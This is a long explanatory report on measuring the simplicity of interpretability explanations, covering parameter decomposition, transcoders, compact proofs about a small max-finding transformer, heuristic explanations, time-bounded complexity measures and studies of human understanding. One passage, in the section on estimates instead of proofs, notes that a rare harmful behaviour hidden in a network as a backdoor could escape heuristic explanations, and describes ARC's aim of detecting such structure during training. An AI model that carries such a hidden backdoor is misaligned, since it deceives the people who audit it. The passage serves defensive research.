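Even a rank-one piece can contain more than one mechanism. The six-neuron network from the start of this report has input weights 2, 0.5, 4, −1, −3 and −0.5. They form a matrix with one column, so its rank is one. The explanation by groups splits this column in two:

(2, 0.5, 4, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, −1, −3, −0.5)

When x is positive, the second column leaves its neurons at zero, so we can remove any amount of it without changing the output. When x is negative, we can do the same with the first. The network therefore needs one rank-one piece on each input. It needs the same number if we leave the column whole, so neither rank nor the number of active pieces favours the split. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports signs of this problem in trained decompositions, where some pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the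 activations pointed along v or against it.

In a theoretical example, layers only 21 neurons wide contain 64 rank-one circuits, with one active at a time. The circuits form eight groups of eight, and those in a group share source or target neurons. If eight circuits all write in the direction u, their sum is u(v₁ + v₂ + … + v₈)ᵀ, which still has rank one. Eight pieces, each combining eight circuits, therefore score as well on both measures as 64 separate circuits.

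The 2026 method deals with this by adding a penalty on how often each piece is important. When every importance is either 0 or 1, the penalty is

(1/N) Σ_c s_c log2(1 + s_c)

where N is the number of inputs and s_c is the number on which piece c is important. The logarithm makes one piece that is important on half the inputs cost more than two that are each important on a quarter. The table applies it to 1,000 inputs for the six-neuron network, half of them positive and half negative, and to 6,400 inputs that use the 64 circuits equally often.

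| Network | Pieces | Active per input | Rank of each piece | Frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six neurons | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9.97 |
| Six neurons | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8.97 |
| 64 circuits | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9.65 |
| 64 circuits | 64 | 1 | 1 | 6.66 |

The justification is that frequently used pieces need more precise numbers. If we store a piece's numbers with b bits each, the rounding error is roughly proportional to 2^(−b). The error does harm only on the s inputs where the piece is important. If the harm on each grows with the square of the error, the total is proportional to s × 2^(−2b), and keeping it below a fixed limit requires

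b ≥ ½ log2 s + constant

A piece that is important four times as often therefore needs one more bit for every number in it. We write out the piece for each of the s inputs it helps to explain, so the total number of bits for it includes a term that grows with s log2 s.

This argument assumes that rounding errors are equally harmful in every piece and harmless wherever a piece is unimportant. The researchers say they arrived at the formula largely by trial and error and are not confident it is the best choice. The penalty is also useful only in combination with the removal test, because by itself it would favour the lookup table. Each of the made-up components is important only once, which gives a penalty of 1, the lowest possible for a set with one active component per input.

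### A language model in 9,972 pieces

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Riggs, 2025) extended the random-removal method to transformers, including part of GPT-2 small. The adversarial method was the first to decompose a whole language model. That model has four layers and 67 million weights. The method decomposed 24 matrices, which contain about 28 million of the weights. The other weights mostly convert tokens into activations and back.

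Of the 38,912 pieces available to the method, only 9,972 stayed live, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. On average, 205 of the live pieces, or 2.1 per cent, were important at each token position.

Each piece contains 1,536 numbers if it belongs to an attention matrix and 3,840 if it belongs to an MLP. The 205 pieces active on one input therefore contain between 315,000 and 787,000 numbers, or 1 to 3 per cent of the 28 million weights. Identifying which 205 are active takes about 1,400 more bits. All the live pieces together contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, so the full set may be no smaller than the weights it describes.

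The short description also loses some of the model's ability. The researchers measured the model's next-token prediction loss (lower is better) with different pieces left in place. These measurements leave out the small remainder needed to make the pieces add up exactly to the weights.

| What stays in place | Loss | Share of original training needed for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| The original network | 2.71 | 100% |
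| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important pieces and random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Every piece, scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With only the important pieces, the model is about as good as the original was 12 per cent of the way through its training. Removing the other pieces raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94, so they do have some effect.

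Deliberately harmful removals do much more damage. The researchers measured how far the output probabilities moved from the original network's using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, 3.84 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. Guessing evenly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8. Removing some sets of supposedly unneeded pieces therefore severely damages the output, and the researchers think a better decomposition could be much more resistant to such removals.

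The number of pieces is less arbitrary than the size of a dictionary. When the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, counted with a slightly different definition of "live", while the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. But the pieces vary between training runs. Across runs with different random seeds, the average similarity between the direction a piece writes and its closest match in another run was 0.48, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.81 for per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions.

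Counting pieces can also give a different number of parts from counting attention heads. Several heads in the model's second layer attend to recent tokens, and one piece of the query matrix and one of the key matrix account for much of this behaviour across those heads. Describing the behaviour with this pair may be simpler than listing the heads, but both pieces are important on more than 96 per cent of tokens, so the pair does little to explain what is special about any one input.

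*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) looks only for the mechanisms that process a chosen set of inputs, which takes much less computing power than decomposing the full model.

### Three ways of counting active parts

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* tests whether weight pieces give shorter descriptions than features by comparing the pieces with two kinds of transcoder. A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP, while each feature in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the outputs of several MLPs. The researchers replaced all four of the model's MLPs at once and plotted the increase in loss against the number of active parts.

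An active part is not the same thing in each method. In this model, a per-layer feature reads one direction of 768 numbers and writes another, so it contains 1,536 numbers. A cross-layer feature that starts in the first layer writes to all four, which brings it to 3,840. A weight piece in an MLP also contains 3,840, but it covers only one of the MLP's two matrices. The researchers therefore counted in three ways:

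- **Active parts per module.** Each active feature or piece counts as one, and the two matrices of an MLP are separate modules.
- **Active parts per MLP output.** This includes every cross-layer feature that contributes to an MLP's output, and the pieces from both of its matrices.
- **Active numbers.** This adds up all the numbers in the active parts, so larger parts count for more.

On all three counts, the weight pieces gave a smaller increase in loss for the same number of active parts. This is stronger evidence than a single count would give, because the ranking is the same whichever count is used.

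But the comparison was not quite fair, because the researchers had trained the weight pieces to match the model's final output and the transcoders to match the activations at each layer. When they trained the transcoders on the final output too, the weight pieces' overall advantage disappeared. Per-layer transcoders with 16 active features raised the loss by about 0.23 under the conditions they were trained for, compared with about 0.42 for the weight pieces.

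During training, each transcoder can receive either the original network's activations or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. Transcoders trained on the original activations raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when they received activations containing each other's errors. Those trained with the errors raised the loss by 1.6 to 2.2 on the original activations, apparently because they had learned to compensate for one another as well as imitating the MLPs. The weight pieces raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in either case. So for a fixed number of active parts, the best transcoders match the outputs more closely in one setting, but the weight pieces give a description that still works in others.

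The advantage may also depend on the model. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) compared the adversarial method with its own on one matrix from each of three larger models. Its own method trains a set of activation features and a set of weight pieces together, and each feature switches one piece on and off. Both methods used the same number of rank-one pieces, with an average of 32 active at a time, so by these measures their descriptions were equally simple.

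A language model then saw four examples on which a piece was active and one on which it was not, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing at random would score 0.20. The adversarial method scored 0.20 and the joint method 0.62 on a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, and they scored 0.22 and 0.57 on one from Qwen-3-8B. These tests were run on single matrices by a rival method's developers, but they show that methods can produce very different pieces at equal rank and equal sparsity.

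Cao and colleagues do not require their pieces to add up to the weights, or the output to survive every combination of removals, because they found that training for these properties had mixed or negative effects. Their training therefore does not explicitly rule out a lookup table, but they have other evidence that the pieces correspond to something in the network. When they removed the pieces linked to a chosen feature from Qwen-3-8B's weights, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random pieces. For the adversarial method, the ratio was 0.9. They also argue that a transcoder is a special case of parameter decomposition, because each of its features reads one direction and writes another. If so, the approaches differ mainly in what the training requires of the parts, rather than in whether the parts are features or weights.

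### Short weights and short computations

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* concludes that minimising the description length of the weights used on an input is "merely a proxy measure" for the description length of the forward pass, the calculation that turns the input into an output. The researchers call finding a principled, general measure of how simple a piece's computation is an open problem.

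Weight matrices can have low rank even when the network computes a complicated function. In a network with one input, one output and a single layer of neurons, the matrix leading into the neurons has one column and the matrix leading out has one row. Both have rank one, whether there are six neurons or 600. If each neuron also has its own threshold, 600 neurons can produce a graph with 600 bends. Rank doesn't reflect the thresholds or the bends because it measures only how a matrix combines its inputs, not what the neurons do with the results.

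Pieces can also interact inside a neuron. Suppose one piece contributes 3 to a neuron's input and another contributes −2. If negative inputs give an activation of zero, the neuron's activation is 1 with both pieces, 3 with the first alone and 0 with the second alone. Describing each piece's effect separately therefore doesn't give the activation for the pair. With 205 active pieces there are 20,910 pairs, although most pairs belong to different matrices and many never contribute to the same neuron.

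The researchers roughly estimated these interactions from how strongly two pieces connect to the same neurons and how often they are active together. Most pairs in the first MLP hardly interacted. Many of the strong interactions were within groups of pieces that belong together, or involved a few pieces that interact with almost everything. The second MLP had many more strong interactions, which the researchers think may mean that their decomposition of that layer is faulty. The estimate does not measure how much any interaction affects the model's output.

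Even for the weights alone, the length of a description depends on a price that someone has to choose. To group rank-one pieces into larger components, the researchers minimise

Σ_i s_i (log2 k + α r_i)

Here k is the number of components, s_i is how often component i is active and r_i is its total rank. The first term is the number of bits needed to name the active components, and the second is the number needed to write out their contents, at α bits per unit of rank. If two equally common components among about 10,000 are each active 90 per cent of the time the other is, merging them shortens the description only if α is below about 60 bits. Writing out a rank-one component of an MLP at 8 bits per number would take about 30,000 bits. With α that large, merging would shorten the description only if the components were almost always active together. The researchers treat α as an adjustable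 setting and did not tune it carefully.

The diagrams they draw from the pieces also don't describe the computation, because they are attribution graphs, like Anthropic's, and show only how strongly each piece influenced later ones. A computational graph would give the function each part applies to its inputs, so someone could calculate the output from the graph alone.

For example, suppose one part of a network computes a × b and another computes a + b − 1. When a and b are both 1, both parts output 1, and a small change in either input has the same effect on both outputs, so an attribution graph based on gradients would look the same for both. When a and b are both 2, the outputs are 4 and 3. Someone with only the first graph could tell which inputs mattered in the first case, but could not predict the output in the second. Gradients can also understate an influence. If an attention head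 already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change in its input barely affects it, but removing that input altogether might affect it much more.

A measure of the computation would have to count these functions and interactions as well as the pieces. One alternative is to measure how long it takes to prove something about the network's outputs. That depends on how the parts work together as well as on how many numbers they contain.

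## Is a short explanation also one that is quick to check?

Lucius Bushnaq, one of the developers of parameter decomposition, has said that he wants to know how a combustion engine works rather than read a description of every plate and cable in a Toyota Corolla, so the length of an accurate blueprint doesn't much interest him. Jason Gross replied, in *All of Jason Gross's Comments + Replies*, that we should measure how far an explanation compresses "the program trace of running the network on every datapoint in pretrain", rather than the length of the blueprint, which here is the list of weights.

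A short explanation can take a very long time to check. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a small transformer that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. Its 8,320 weights take up about 266,000 bits at 32 bits each, but running it on all 64^4 (16.8 million) possible inputs takes about 2^47 (140 trillion) operations. A version that reads twenty numbers needs only 512 more weights, or 6 per cent more, but running it on every possible input takes about 2^148 operations. That is roughly 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020.

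### How the network finds the largest number

The network has one layer with one attention head and no MLP. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points. On average, the copies were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs. The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to.

The head scores each number and turns the scores into shares of attention. On average the score rises by 1.236 from one number to the next, so each number gets about 3.4 (e^1.236) times as much attention as the number just below it. If the input is 10, 20, 37, 40, the 40 gets about 98 per cent of the attention. If the input is 39, 39, 39, 40, the 40 gets only 53 per cent.

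Copying works because attending to a number raises that number's output score above the others, by about 22 on average. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens on about 0.01 per cent of inputs. The order of the numbers hardly matters, since accuracy stayed almost exactly the same when the researchers removed the part of the attention scores that depends on position.

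### From an explanation to a proof

Gross and colleagues use this explanation to prove statements of the form

share of inputs on which the network is right ≥ b

Each proof has two parts. The first is a program that takes the network's weights and computes b. The second is an argument on paper that, for any network of this design, the program never overstates the accuracy. The argument is short compared with the program's run, so they measure the length of a proof by the number of operations in that run. (They leave the small differences between exact and rounded arithmetic to later work.)

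The simplest program runs the network on every input. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network.

A second proof needs far fewer cases. Attention takes a weighted average, so the numbers other than the largest and the last do the most harm when they are all copies of the most harmful one. So if the network is right on every sequence made from the largest number, the last number and one other number in the input, it is right on the input itself. There are at most 64^3 such triples, however many numbers the network reads, so the researchers call this the cubic proof. Gross told Daniel Filan (2025), in *40*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety, that this step needs only the insight that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single token. The proof treats everything else as error.

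To get below 64^3 cases, a proof has to use the fact that larger numbers get more attention. The sub-cubic proof groups all the numbers well below the largest and assumes that each does as much harm as the worst of them. If a smaller number is too close to the largest, the proof counts the network as wrong. For example, a proof that did this whenever a smaller number was within three of the largest could certify at most (61/64)^4, or about 83 per cent, of inputs.

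A proof has to assume that the parts an explanation leaves out take whatever values do the most damage, a method Gross and colleagues call "pessimal ablation". Because the proofs work case by case, researchers can also give extra weight to the inputs that worry them most, though the bound may then be much worse.

### Operations and unexplained dimensions

The researchers tried 102 kinds of proof on each of the 151 networks. The table gives average results for five of these kinds of proof, with the two counts rounded to the nearest power of two.

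| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 2^30 | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 2^14 | 0.9531 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 2^13 | 0.702 |
| Low-rank attention | 2^22 | 2^12 | 0.675 |
| Quadratic attention | 2^21 | 2^12 | 0.316 |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force and loses less than 5 percentage points of accuracy. It also scales well to networks that read twenty numbers, certifying 88 per cent accuracy in under two minutes.

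The unexplained dimension is meant to measure how much a proof leaves to brute-force checking. It is the number of free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about the network's structure are correct. The brute-force proof makes no such assumptions, so the description is a table of 64 output scores for each of 64^4 inputs, or 2^30 numbers. The cubic proof assumes that the network splits into separate paths, so the description needs three 64-by-64 tables and two 64-by-4 tables, a total of 12,800 numbers, or about 2^14. Listing the network's 8,320 weights would give a shorter description, but the list would not show how accurate the network is.

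Across all the proofs, shorter ones tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, but not always. The sub-cubic proof takes about half as many operations as the low-rank proof, yet leaves about twice as many dimensions unexplained. The low-rank proof replaces the table of attention scores with a much simpler approximation and a limit on the error. It probably takes more operations because, in such a small network, checking the approximation adds more work than using it saves. Both differences are small, since each count differs by a single power of two after rounding. For networks that read five, ten or twenty numbers, the rounded operation counts are equal.

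In the table, the proofs that use more understanding certify less accuracy. Gross and colleagues argue that this is expected when compression loses information, and that the fair comparison is between proofs of the same kind. In that comparison, better explanations do help. The low-rank approximation fits some of the 151 networks better than others, and the better it fits, the more accuracy a proof of a given length can certify. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the quality of the fit accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in the bound. The length of a proof can therefore serve as a measure of simplicity, and the tightness of its bound as a measure of faithfulness.

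A compact proof uses a fact about the network only if that fact makes the proof shorter. The attention scores rise in nearly a straight line from token 0 to token 63, which most people would mention in an explanation, but none of the proofs uses this fact. The researchers also couldn't find a way to prove that the head copies correctly that needed little computation. Even their shortest proofs work out the full 64 by 64 copying table, and they take this as a sign that they don't fully understand the copying.

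### Small errors that might add up

The main obstacle to shorter proofs is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices, and almost all of it is one simple pattern, "larger numbers score higher". In the network they examined most closely, this pattern has a strength of about 7,400, while the next strongest has a strength of about 15. After they remove the main patterns from each matrix, the rest looks random and has almost no effect, but a proof still has to show that the effect is this small for every input.

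Multiplying out the matrices shows exactly how far this remainder could shift one number's score relative to another's, but this takes too much computation for the shortest proofs. Methods that need less computation give much larger limits. The last column compares the limits with the normal gap between the scores of neighbouring numbers, which is about 7 in these units.

| Method | Largest possible shift | Shift in gaps between neighbouring numbers |
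|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out some of them and bound the rest | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four | 43 | 6 |
| Assume the worst at each matrix in turn | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four | 2,732 | 390 |

The true shift is too small to make the network prefer 39 to 40, but a proof that uses a limit of 97 can't rule out that the network attends more to 30 than to 43. The quadratic proof uses a limit of this kind, and its certified accuracy is less than half that of the low-rank proof.

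The true shift is small because random errors mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why they cancel, in which case no short proof could give one. In Filan's interview, Gross compares this to showing that a set of random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. They almost always are, but confirming it requires checking every pair. He suggests changing the network instead, by training it further to suppress the noise or by replacing random directions with systematically chosen ones.

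Later work studied a network that does modular addition (adding numbers as on a clock face). Gross told Filan that the hardest part to compress was its MLP, where the activations stop being simple sums. The researchers compressed it by noticing that its neurons together approximate an integral, with each neuron contributing one box under a curve. The proof then has to bound the error from using a limited number of boxes. Gross and other colleagues have also written compact proofs for networks that compute group operations. The methods for bounding matrix errors carried over unchanged to both projects, which is some evidence that this tedious work needs doing only once.

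### Estimates instead of proofs

ARC, which funded the compact-proofs project, drew a more pessimistic lesson from it. ARC thinks provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks because a proof must account for every way the parts could interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with the behaviour. Each interaction adds an error term, and the proof has to use the worst-case value of that term.

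Mathematicians have the same difficulty with π, whose digits show no known pattern. They are confident that about a tenth of the digits are zeros, but they have not proved it. ARC wants explanations based on the way people reason about π, which is to assume that there is no further structure until someone points it out. It calls these heuristic explanations. For the network that finds the largest number, ARC published an estimate of the accuracy that roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. This estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds were. ARC judges such explanations by surprise accounting, whose two terms correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound.

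But a heuristic explanation can be wrong in a way that a proof can't. If someone has hidden a rare, harmful behaviour in a network, an explanation that assumes the unexplained parts are random will miss it. ARC accepts that newly found structure can overturn its estimates, and hopes to make them reliable by searching thoroughly for structure, including during training, when a backdoor would form. This search is also hard, as ARC's work on the AlgZoo networks showed.

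The two approaches may be compatible. Filan suggested computing a random sample of the entries in the noisy table and inferring that the rest are probably small. Gross liked the idea but had not worked it out. He sees heuristic arguments as proofs about the structured parts of a network, combined with default assumptions or sampling for the rest. He adds that ARC sees them differently.

### Quick to check and quick to find

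A compact proof is quick to check but may be very slow to find. Gross doesn't count the time researchers spend studying the network or training tools to analyse it. If a proof contains a long string that took months of computing to find, Gross counts only the work of using the string.

This rule can make a larger object simpler than a smaller one. A transcoder with 25,000 features for one MLP in GPT-2 small would contain about 38 million numbers, eight times as many as the MLP. But if the proof already lists the active features and their strengths, and 65 features are active, computing the output takes about 50,000 multiplications, compared with 4.7 million for the MLP. Gross makes the general point to Filan that a wide, sparse replacement "decompresses" the network but can compress the trace. The replacement reduces the total computation only if the proof can also bound the transcoder's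 errors with little computation.

By March 2025 Gross was trying to do this with crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of all layers at once. The proof would contain the features active on every piece of text in the dataset. A checker would first compute the loss the network would have if the crosscoder were perfect, then bound how far the crosscoder is from the real network. Doing the second step separately for every input would save nothing, so the plan was to run each feature through the network and bound how strongly each pair of features interacts.

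A set of 10,000 features has about 50 million pairs, so the method saves work only on a dataset much larger than that. Gross expected the first bounds to be useless unless there were nearly as many features as data points. He still hoped to learn from them, because the pairs that add most to the error show where the list of features is an incomplete explanation.

### Charging for time

A short explanation can take longer to run than a long one. A table that lists the largest number for each of the 16.8 million inputs takes up about 100 million bits, but it gives any answer in one step. A 1,000-bit program that decodes a message by trying every possible 40-bit key could need a trillion attempts. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't include those attempts because it measures only the program's length.

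Leonid Levin proposed a measure that charges for both. If a program p is |p| bits long and runs for t(p) steps, the complexity of its output x is

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log2 t(p) : p outputs x }

Levin's measure adds one bit to a program's score each time its running time doubles. In the example of the key, storing the key makes the program 40 bits longer but removes up to 2^40 attempts, so the versions with and without the stored key score about the same. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Levin's measure is computable, because counting running time limits how long we need to run each candidate.

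Roughly speaking, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2002 speed prior halves a program's probability with each extra bit of length and with each doubling of its running time. This makes its predictions computable, though they can be less accurate than those of a prior that ignores running time.

A logarithmic penalty for running time is very small compared with the work of checking. For the proofs about the small transformer, it adds 47 bits to the brute-force proof's score and 25 to the cubic proof's. Both programs need the weights, so the cubic proof scores as simpler only if its code is less than 22 bits longer, which is under three typed characters. For networks that read twenty numbers, the difference is 119 bits, or about fifteen characters. Levin's measure would therefore probably rank the brute-force proof as simpler even when no computer could finish it. Counting operations directly, as Gross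 and colleagues do, gives the opposite ranking. Someone has to decide how many bits to add for each step, just as someone has to set the penalty for each unit of rank in parameter decomposition.

Charles Bennett's logical depth measures running time separately from program length, so it needs no rule for trading one against the other. An object's depth is the running time of the fastest program that outputs it, among programs at most s bits longer than the shortest one. A string of a million zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow because its shortest program does little more than copy it out. AlphaZero's weights may be deep, since the only known short description of them involves repeating the training. Reporting depth with a short explanation would usefully warn readers that checking it may be slow, but nobody can compute depth in general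 because it depends on the length of the shortest program.

### An observer with limited time

Finzi and colleagues set a deadline instead of a price. They consider only programs that can assign a probability to any possible dataset within T steps, and they choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log2 1/P(X)]

This is the two-part code with a time limit. The length of the chosen program is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure an observer can find within that limit. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures the information that looks random to that observer.

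The difference from the older measures is clearest for a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from a random one. Suppose it turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The string's Kolmogorov complexity is at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator, and Levin's measure is also low because the generator runs quickly given the seed. But an observer who doesn't know the seed can't find it in a reasonable time. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for observers limited to polynomial time, the entropy of such strings is nearly their full length and their epiplexity is close to a small constant. The proof holds for any generator that meets the cryptographic definition, though no one has proved that such generators exist.

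Searching all programs that meet the deadline is impossible, so the researchers use neural networks as the programs. Counting the bits needed to store a network's weights would greatly overstate the structure it has learned, so they instead estimate how many bits it takes to describe the training that produced the weights. The simplest estimate is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 4 bits per token to 2 over the first million tokens and then stays flat, the estimate is a million bits. A more rigorous method, which adds up the differences between a student network and the teacher that generates its training data, usually gives lower figures but ranks datasets similarly.

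Epiplexity measures the structure in a dataset, not in the mechanism of a particular network, and the program used to estimate it is itself a network that someone would have to explain. But epiplexity shows why an observer with limited time may need a longer explanation than one with unlimited time. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. With unlimited time, those rules are enough to predict any future state. Someone with less time has to learn about the objects that emerge, such as gliders (small patterns that travel across the grid), and how they behave when they meet. This account is longer than the rules and follows entirely from them, but it lets the observer make predictions that would otherwise take too long.

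## Are shorter explanations easier for people to understand?

People who read about a neural network have limited time, like the observer in the Game of Life example. But what they already know can make a long explanation easy or a short one hard. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the letters CIAFBINSA. A reader who recognises the CIA, the FBI and the NSA has to remember three things instead of nine letters.

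### Representation cost and interpretation cost

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* includes the reader in the description length by dividing it into two costs. The representation cost is the number of bits needed to describe the parts of a network and how they connect:

representation cost = L(wiring) + Σ L(part)

The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to connect what each part does to concepts the reader already has. The representation cost depends only on the decomposition and the code, but the interpretation cost also depends on the reader.

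The framework considers only explanations faithful enough that someone with nothing else could rebuild what each part does, to within a set error. This excludes labels such as "a mathematical function", which are true of every part and so don't distinguish between them. The best remaining explanation is the one with the shortest total description length. This total is an upper bound on the length needed, because describing the wiring, the parts and their meanings one after another is a valid way to convey an explanation but may not be the shortest.

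Suppose researchers replace one decomposition with another that takes fewer bits to represent. By the paper's parsimony criterion, the explanation gets no longer overall if and only if

fall in representation cost ≥ rise in interpretation cost

The table applies this to a network that identifies animals and their colours. All the numbers are invented.

| Decomposition | Wiring | Parts | Representation cost | Interpretation cost | Total |
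|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original layers | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| One part for animals, one for colours | 200 | 500 | 700 | 600 | 1,300 |
| Parts that mix animals and colours | 150 | 350 | 500 | 1,200 | 1,700 |

Separating animals from colours saves 300 bits of representation and adds 100 of interpretation, so it meets the criterion. The mixed parts save 500 bits of representation but add 700 of interpretation, because readers have no existing concept for "brown dog or white cat, but not both". Someone who counted only the representation bits would choose the mixed parts. The short code that sends property A, and then whether B differs from A, also saves bits of representation but adds more of interpretation.

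The criterion follows from adding the two costs, but it is hard to apply. The paper describes the interpretation cost as subjective and gives no method for measuring it. According to the paper, researchers have mostly worked on the representation cost because restructuring a model is easier than finding out what suits a reader.

Dividing a network into simpler parts also adds connections between them. The paper relies here on a result from approximation theory about functions built from many small functions that each depend on only a few variables. These include every function a computer can calculate efficiently, and deep networks can approximate them efficiently. The number of small functions grows only polynomially, so the diagram of parts and connections should stay manageable. But polynomial growth still allows millions of parts, and a trained network may not use the decomposition that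 the theorem proves exists.

### Do networks and people use the same concepts?

Many interpretability researchers hope that shorter explanations are usually easier for people to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state a version of this hope as the weak principle of explanatory optimism. Roughly, it holds that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that has learned to explain its subject matter. The idea is that the regularities that help with a task are often the ones people use to think about it. For example, a network that identifies birds would benefit from representing beaks, as birdwatchers do. If this idea is right, a method that compresses the network by finding its regularities should also find familiar concepts.

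Researchers can choose a code that gives short descriptions to the kinds of representation they expect people to find easy, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* proves that compression always meets the parsimony criterion if a representation with a shorter code is never harder to interpret. The proof does not assume explanatory optimism, but it does assume that the code ranks representations by how easily readers can interpret them. Choosing such a code requires knowing what readers find easy.

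Sceptics among alignment researchers argue that a manual written in human language can be short only to the extent that language uses bits more efficiently than a network's weights do. Suppose a network with 100 billion weights has a loss of 2 nats per token, and a 300-kilobyte manual explains enough of it to account for a loss of 2.5. At 16 bits per weight, the network takes up 1.6 trillion bits and the manual 2.4 million, so the manual is about 670,000 times shorter. A fairer comparison would be with the smallest network that reaches a loss of 2.5, but even if that network had only a billion weights, the manual would be about 6,700 times shorter. Language will use bits less efficiently wherever the network relies on concepts that people lack.

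An explanation in human language can be shorter than the network's weights because the reader already knows a great deal. "It knows the capital of every country" takes a few words for someone who knows what capitals are, while the network needs weights for each one. Weights can also be wasteful, as in the six-neuron network. The argument therefore doesn't refute explanatory optimism, but it does show that optimists are making a large claim, because a short manual for a large model is possible only if most of what the model has learned overlaps with what its readers know. Interpretability researchers have found many orderly mechanisms, but these account for a small share of what any large language model does, so people's views on whether a short manual is possible still depend mainly on what they expected beforehand.

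### New ideas slow readers more than extra lines

Lage and colleagues measured how much several kinds of complexity slow readers down. Their explanations were sets of rules, such as "rainy and grumpy or calm → dairy or vegetables". The rules supposedly came from a machine-learning system that recommends meals or medicines to aliens, but the researchers wrote them by hand. They chose aliens so that nobody could use what they knew about real diets or diseases.

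The researchers recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments, and analysed the responses of the 367 who passed the practice questions and took no long breaks. Each person used the rules to predict the system's recommendation, check a given recommendation, and say whether a change in the situation would alter the answer. The table shows how each kind of complexity changed the average time for a correct answer, in seconds.

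| Change to the explanation | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more term in each conclusion | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | +0.9 | +1.9 |
| Writing concepts out in place instead of naming them | −7.9 | −13.0 |

Adding a new concept slowed readers about as much as adding five or six lines. Repeating a condition had an effect small enough to be due to chance. After a correction for the number of tests, the effects of new concepts and of how the rules presented them were statistically clear in both settings, but the effects of lines and terms were clear in only one. None of the changes clearly affected accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed.

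The last row counts against the idea that shorter explanations are easier to understand. Naming a repeated condition is a basic way to shorten a text, but here it made people 8 to 13 seconds slower than when the rules spelled out the condition each time. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that separate definitions may make a set of rules harder to scan. Each question also concerned a new alien, so readers had little chance to benefit from learning a name. Someone who spends weeks on one network might find that names such as "residual stream" soon save time.

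Questions about changes were the hardest. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer them than to predict a recommendation, and got more of them wrong. This matters for mechanistic explanations because researchers often want to use them to work out what would happen if they changed part of a network.

### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

An explanation's simulatability is how well it lets someone predict a model's outputs. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a simpler model has higher simulatability, in four experiments with 3,800 people. The model estimated the prices of New York apartments by multiplying each input by a fixed number and adding up the results. Some people saw a version with two inputs, bathrooms and floor area, and others saw one with eight. Some saw the fixed numbers,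 such as $350,000 per bathroom, and others saw only the estimates. The two versions gave the same estimates for nearly all the apartments, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 998 people each saw one of these four presentations. Those who saw the numbers for the two-input model predicted its estimates best. Based on the published test statistics, their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations lower than the other three groups'. A repeat with lower prices gave a similar result. People who saw the fullest explanation, with all eight numbers, did worst in both experiments, even worse than those who saw no numbers, though the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data.

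But being able to predict the model did not help people use it. The group that could predict it best followed its estimates no more closely than the group that saw eight inputs and no numbers, even though following the estimates more closely would have made everyone more accurate.

Seeing the numbers also made people worse at noticing a serious mistake. The model priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who saw the numbers corrected this less than those who didn't, by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the repeat. The difference disappeared in a third experiment, where people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model.

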